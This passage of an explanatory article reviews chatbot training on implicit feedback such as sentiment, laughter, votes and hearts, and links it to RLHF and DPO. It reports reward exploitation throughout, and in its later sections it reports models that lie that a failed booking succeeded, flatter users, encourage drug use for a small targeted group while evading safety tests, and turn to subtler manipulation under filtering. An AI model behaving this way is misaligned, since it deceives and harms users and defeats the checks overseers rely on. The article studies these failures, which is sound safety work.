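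The bots learned to raise their reward, but users liked them less as a result, rating them well below the prior model. The gap of almost four points is too large to be due to chance. The pattern was the same when the group started from a stronger base model, which had extra training to track sentiment and meaning. That model scored 18.59 ± 1.76 before RL, and the best bot in the same comparison of algorithms scored 14.67 ± 1.82.

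Diversity fell the most, from 4.05 to 2.65 for the better of the two bots with the penalty. Jaques and colleagues found that all the RL bots repeated themselves more than the prior model did, although the reward penalized repetition. They suspected that the data set was too small, so that the bots had settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards.

The algorithm itself seems to have been sound. The group also tested it on two standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. The score in these problems measures exactly what the designers want. Across 50 runs per condition on the pole task, the method consistently beat both ordinary offline Q-learning and Batch Constrained Q-learning. Conversation has no such score. A user who says "thank you" to a bot's good wishes may only be polite, and the sentiment detector can't distinguish politeness from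 real feeling.

### Did reactions work better than votes?

In the thesis, Jaques concluded that learning from implicit, affective signals is "more effective" than relying on people's manual labels. The evidence comes from bots that the group trained on one reward each, including one that learned only from the up and down votes on the chat page. All the bots used the full method with Ψ-learning. The next table gives their total ratings on both base models, though some rewards appear in only one of the two experiments.

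| Reward | First base model | Stronger base model |
|---|---|---|
| None (prior model) | 16.03 ± 1.93 | 18.59 ± 1.76 |
| Users' votes | 14.53 ± 1.96 | 13.00 ± 1.65 |
| User sentiment | 14.40 ± 2.25 | 15.40 ± 1.49 |
| User laughter | 14.28 ± 1.96 | 12.98 ± 1.60 |
| Bot asks questions | 14.05 ± 2.14 | 14.71 ± 1.63 |
| Bot's own sentiment | 12.05 ± 1.91 | – |
| Less repetition by the bot | 15.48 ± 1.97 | – |

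On the stronger base model, sentiment scored 2.4 points higher than votes. If the two sets of ratings are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that difference is about 0.2 to 4.6. The interval barely excludes zero, and sentiment was the best of eight rewards the group tried.

The advantage disappeared on the other base model, where votes were ahead by 0.13 points, with an uncertainty of about 3 points either way. The 2020 paper still states that sentiment gave the highest-quality bot. On the single question about quality, sentiment led votes by 2.60 to 2.53, but each figure is uncertain by about half a point either way, and the bot that learned from sentiment did no better than the prior model, which scored 2.65. Laughter, the other emotional reaction in the table, was level with votes or slightly behind in both experiments.

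The bot trained to repeat itself less had the highest total on the first base model. Its reward doesn't depend on anyone's reactions and addresses repetition, which RL had made worse.

Jaques and colleagues said that training on votes worked poorly because votes were scarce, whereas sentiment was available for every reply. They noted that the bot trained on votes did not even get more upvotes than the others, which fits this explanation. But they used the votes directly as rewards. They could instead have trained a second network to predict how people would vote on messages that had no votes, much as Knox and Stone's TAMER predicts a trainer's approval. The experiment can't show how well votes would have worked with such a predictor.

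Ratings were low overall, and the authors conceded that their rewards were not enough to improve on the prior model, "at least with the limited offline training data" they had. They thought it unlikely that the eight signals cover everything that makes a good conversation, and left open what a chatbot should optimize. Incomplete rewards seem to be only part of the problem, because the bots that learned from votes, which are people's own judgments of messages, also scored below their prior models, by 1.5 points in one experiment and 5.6 in the other. Scarce data probably caused some of the drop, whatever the reward.

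The authors also argued that the method is useful when a company needs a bot to be polite or appropriate and will accept a somewhat duller conversation in return.

### Rewarding whole messages

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) tried to get that kind of control without the loss of quality. They saw a weakness in rewarding a bot word by word, because a message can score low for a reason that no single word explains, such as repeating something from three turns earlier.

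Their chatbot first chooses a list of numbers $z$ that represents the gist of the next message, and then chooses words to express it. They treated the first step as the decision of a "manager" and the second as that of a "worker", and trained both together to minimize

$$-\left(\alpha R^m \ln p(z|s) + \beta R^w \ln \pi(a|z,s)\right)$$

Here $R^m$ and $R^w$ are the future rewards of the manager and the worker, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts. When a high reward follows a response, training makes both its gist and its wording more likely in similar conversations. In the experiments, the manager and the worker received the same reward.

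No users took part in the training. The bot practiced with a fixed copy of itself in conversations of seven messages, because longer ones tended to drift off topic. Software scored these simulated conversations and rewarded the bot for positive sentiment, asking questions, similarity to its partner's message, less repetition and less toxic language. The sentiment score therefore measured how cheerful the bot's own messages sounded, not how a person reacted to them.

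This worked well for reducing toxic language. The prior model swore in 1.5% of its replies to 10,000 test messages, and training against toxicity cut that rate by more than two thirds. The effect on ratings was small. With all five rewards combined, the new bot scored 14.49 points and the prior model 14.27. These totals come from four seven-point scales, so they are not comparable with those above. Saleh and colleagues gave no confidence intervals, but those in the 2020 study often extended nearly two points either side of the score, so a lead of 0.22 could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that the bot became less toxic without a visible loss of quality. By contrast, the group's earlier offline method, with the same five rewards, came last of six at 11.17.

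Practice conversations did not prevent reward exploitation. When Saleh and colleagues rewarded questions alone, the bot that learned word by word asked the same question repeatedly. Raters gave it 2.39 out of 7 for quality, the lowest score of the ten bots in that comparison, while the bot that learned from whole messages got the highest, 3.27. Yet people chatted longest with the repetitive bot, and the researchers had recorded chat length as a sign of engagement.

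## Links to preference learning and AI alignment

While Picard's group was building its chatbots, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies have since used to train ChatGPT and other language models. The reward in RLHF also comes from people, but from judgments they give on purpose. Both approaches use a KL penalty, and in both, a system can learn to please people without benefiting them.

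### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which they preferred. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the choices. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards it gives the two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

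$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If the predicted rewards for two clips total 2 and 1, for example, the chance that a person prefers the first clip is 73%. A reinforcement learning agent learned from the predicted rewards while people kept comparing clips of its latest behavior.

Each comparison took a contractor three to five seconds, and 30 minutes to five hours of human time was enough for most tasks. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, because the reward model scored the rest. This weakens the argument that explicit feedback cannot scale, at least when a developer can pay people to give it.

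Jaques and colleagues set the chatbots' reward by hand instead of training a reward model. People did not have to judge each message, but they also could not correct the reward during training. Christiano and colleagues, who learned the reward from human comparisons, found that collecting new comparisons during training kept the agent from exploiting errors in the learned reward.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. Labelers read four continuations of a passage from a book and picked the one that sounded most positive. People preferred the writing of a model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original model's 88% of the time, and to that of a model trained on an automatic sentiment score 77% of the time. The score came from a network trained on Amazon reviews, so it may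 have suited book passages poorly. Still, the result suggests that a few thousand deliberate choices can work better as a training signal than a ready-made sentiment detector.

Explicit judgments can also mislead. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize articles, the models mostly copied whole sentences. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, perhaps because copying is an easy way to be accurate and some labelers looked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

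### What RLHF researchers credit to Jaques

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they followed Jaques's 2017 and 2019 papers in using a KL constraint. Their reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ was

$$R = r(x,y) + \beta\,\big[\log\rho(y|x) - \log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\rho$ the original language model. The constant $\beta$ does the same job as $c$ in the chatbot studies. The penalty keeps the text varied and on topic, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Christiano and colleagues had no language model to stay close to, and their method has no such penalty.

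Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also cite Jaques for this objective, naming *Sequence Tutor* and the 2020 chatbot paper. Their method, DPO, does away with the separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, given earlier as $q^*$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

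where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The predicted chance that a person prefers reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ therefore depends only on the two language models:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

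If $\beta = 1$ and training has doubled the probability of one reply and halved that of the other, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $\sigma(\log 4) = 0.8$. DPO adjusts the language model until such predictions fit people's recorded choices, without using RL.

Rafailov and colleagues credit other researchers with the formula for the best policy. The citations show that Jaques's papers were a recognized source for the penalized objective, but not that RLHF researchers adopted the idea of rewarding emotional reactions, which Ziegler and colleagues mention only as related work. Picard was a co-author of the chatbot papers but not of *Sequence Tutor*.

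### Implicit feedback in larger data sets

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) had far more data than Jaques's group, with 3.1 million messages that people had sent to BlenderBot, a public chatbot. They trained networks to predict how a user would react to a bot message. The bot then wrote 20 candidate replies and used the one with the best predicted reaction.

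Crowdworkers compared the new bot's replies with the ordinary bot's, and a language model checked them for controversial or unfriendly content. In the table, the lead is the share of comparisons that the new bot won minus the share it lost. An asterisk marks a statistically significant lead ($p < 0.05$).

| Reaction the bot aimed for | Lead, in points | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
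|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary bot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| Any reply at all | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of 20 words or more | +12* | 17% | 12.5% |
| A positive reply of five words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% |
| A joyful reply of five words or more | +9.5* | 8.5% | 6% |

Pang and colleagues suggested that the bot designed to get any reply may have provoked people into answering. Choosing replies for joy halved the controversial replies and improved the ratings, whereas ratings had fallen for Jaques's RL bots. However, choosing among 20 replies changes a bot much less than RL does, which left less room to exploit the signal. Avoiding controversy also has a drawback, because people sometimes want to discuss injustice or a bad day.

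In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi found that users' written comments were a less reliable guide. They looked for praise and complaints in LMSYS and WildChat, two large collections of chats with language models. Praise was rare, and the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused.

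Liu and colleagues then trained Vicuna-7B, a small language model, to favor the kind of reply that drew praise over the kind that drew complaints. Its score on WildBench, a test of long, complex requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on LMSYS data and to 24.3 after training on WildChat data. The score of Mistral-7B, another small model, did not change much with LMSYS data and improved with WildChat data.

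They also had a stronger model rewrite each criticized reply to address the complaint, then trained Vicuna on the rewrites. With WildChat data, this version of Vicuna scored higher on the short questions of MT-Bench than one trained on fresh answers generated without using the complaint (6.86 against 6.38), but lower on WildBench (23.4 against 28.0).

A lack of feedback is also hard to interpret. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider a user who may copy an answer from a chat window. They model this as $Y = Y^* T$, where $Y$ is 1 if the user copies the answer, $Y^*$ is 1 if the user likes it, and $T$ is 1 if the user is disposed to act on it. Copying requires both, so a user may like an answer without copying it. People are also more likely to copy some kinds of answer, such as facts, than others, such as small talk.

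Suppose that users like 60% of factual answers and 60% of small talk, but are disposed to act on half of the factual answers and only 5% of the small talk. If they copy only what they both like and are disposed to act on, they copy 30% of the factual answers and 3% of the small talk. A naive reward model that treats copying as liking would then wrongly score small talk as disliked. Wang and colleagues train one network to estimate liking and another to estimate the disposition to act. Given the true rates, there is a 43% chance that a user liked a factual answer they didn't copy, and a 59% chance that they liked small talk they didn't copy.

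Wang and colleagues' method explained 79% of the variation in people's true preferences on a data set about safety, compared with 55% for a model that treated every uncopied answer as disliked. They simulated the copying from explicit ratings, so the test doesn't show how well the correction works on real users. They also assume that a copy always means approval. The same assumption about smiles would be wrong, because viewers in the drawing study smiled at their own faces.

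In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) again used webcams, but to track people's eyes instead of their expressions. Online workers asked language models about topics of their choice while a website recorded their gaze and mouse movements. In 695 side-by-side comparisons, a reward model that read only the text predicted the preferred answer 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. One that used gaze and mouse data reached 64%. That result may be inflated, because Chang and colleagues selected the model's 50 input features using all the data, including the test data. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%.

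Chang and colleagues then used the predictions to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO. An AI judge scored answers from 1 to 10. Mouse data without gaze raised the average score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.19 for both signals together and 0.12 for text alone. Training on the workers' explicit choices raised it by only 0.11 points, but used a different variant of DPO, so the results are not a clean comparison of implicit and explicit feedback. Chang and colleagues warned that their results might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

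### Recent rewards based on emotion

Gaze and copying are implicit feedback but not signs of a particular emotion. Some recent work bases rewards on emotion, though not always a real person's. In *RLVER* (2025), a language model talks to a simulated user whose emotion score, from 0 to 100, changes after every reply. The reward is the final score divided by 100. *RLVER* presents this as a way to keep the model from exploiting a learned reward model, but it could still exploit any difference between the simulated user and real people. *EmoLLM* (2026) reviews several emotion-based rewards and finds that most still rely on rules of thumb or judge one response at a time.

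*Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) trains reward models on recorded reactions from real caregivers. From what a child said, the models predict how positive or negative the caregiver's next reply was. These predictions serve as the reward for small language models. The design combines recorded reactions, as in the chatbot studies, with a learned reward model, as in RLHF.

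Robotics researchers have also tried brain signals. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a simulated robot arm learned to move objects around obstacles using people's neural responses as feedback, and did about as well as it did with a detailed hand-written reward. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports that signals from nearly all of its 12 participants sped up learning. Such signals show that a person has noticed a mistake, which need not involve emotion.

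### The safety claim of 2018

In the drawing paper, Jaques and colleagues argued that an agent motivated by the satisfaction people express "will be less likely to take actions against human interest". This is most plausible when compared with an agent that has a fixed goal and no information about how people feel. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded only for picking things up earns the same amount whether or not it frightens a child. If the child's distress lowers the reward, the robot can learn to stop frightening the child, even if its designers never thought of that situation. The child doesn't need to understand the robot or know how to rate it.

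The objection is that training rewards only expressed satisfaction, which can differ from a person's interests. An agent can make someone smile by helping them, but also by flattering them or hiding bad news. The person reacts before any delayed harm appears, and people who are absent don't react at all. The 2018 paper warns that smiles can be misleading, but it treats misleading smiles as noise in the data and does not discuss an agent that learns to cause them.

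### Evidence from votes and hearts

The best evidence for the objection comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to vote down messages that admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

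In another task, users in a therapy-like chat wanted encouragement for harmful behavior such as drug use, and the model learned to give it. When only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. The trained models often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what pleases them.

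Williams and colleagues used other language models to play the users, and acknowledged that some of the feedback was unrealistic. But the problem in the booking example would also arise if the reward came from sentiment instead of votes, because a relieved "great, thanks!" from a user who believes the lie would get a high sentiment score.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies Meta's AI chatbot, where users can attach a heart to a message. About one message in a thousand received one. Han and colleagues call the heart an implicit signal, but tapping it is deliberate, which makes it closer to a vote than to a smile. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, giving the heart model a weight of 0.1, against 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, increased hearts by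 9.7%. A weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%.

The model's tone became more "bubbly". People often used a heart to end a conversation warmly, and under strong optimization the model began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" According to the paper's introduction, helpfulness and safety were maintained, but in its results both scores fell when hearts counted toward the reward, and helpfulness fell further when hearts had the higher weight.

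OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the model had become too flattering. In its account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

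### Possible safeguards

The KL penalty gives only partial protection, because flattery is ordinary language. If the original model would compliment the user one time in ten, always doing so adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to the penalty, compared with 9.2 for the garbled reply in the earlier example. The average KL divergence can also stay low when a model manipulates only a small group of users. If the model changes its behavior toward 2% of users, with a divergence of 10 in each of those conversations, the average is 0.2.

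Another safeguard is to combine a reward for hearts with one for safety, as Han and colleagues did. They found that the two conflicted, partly because users seldom reward a refusal, even a justified one. The safety reward has to make up for this, and its designers must anticipate what could go wrong. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into their models' training, which barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

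Offline training let Jaques and colleagues test before release, but such testing protects users only if it measures the right thing. Han and colleagues' reward model produced predictions that correlated closely with the number of hearts ten versions of the chatbot received ($r = 0.95$), but it had been trained to predict hearts. None of the ten versions had been trained directly on the reward model, so the correlation might be weaker for a version that had learned to exploit it. OpenAI's release checks for the GPT-4o update did not include a specific test for sycophancy.

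Measuring benefit over a longer period addresses the objection more directly. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. But people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. A better measure would be whether the chatbot's advice worked out or a student learned the material, though these outcomes take longer to observe and are harder to trace to a single reply.

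### The students' later work

Jaques, Shen and Ghandeharioun have continued to work on related problems. Jaques co-authored *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), which presents a method for inferring an individual's preferences from a few of that person's explicit comparisons instead of averaging over everyone. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), Shen and two co-authors studied how the size, noise and information content of preference data affect reward models. In *Who's Asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that whether a safety-trained model reveals harmful content depends strongly on what kind of person it takes the user to be.
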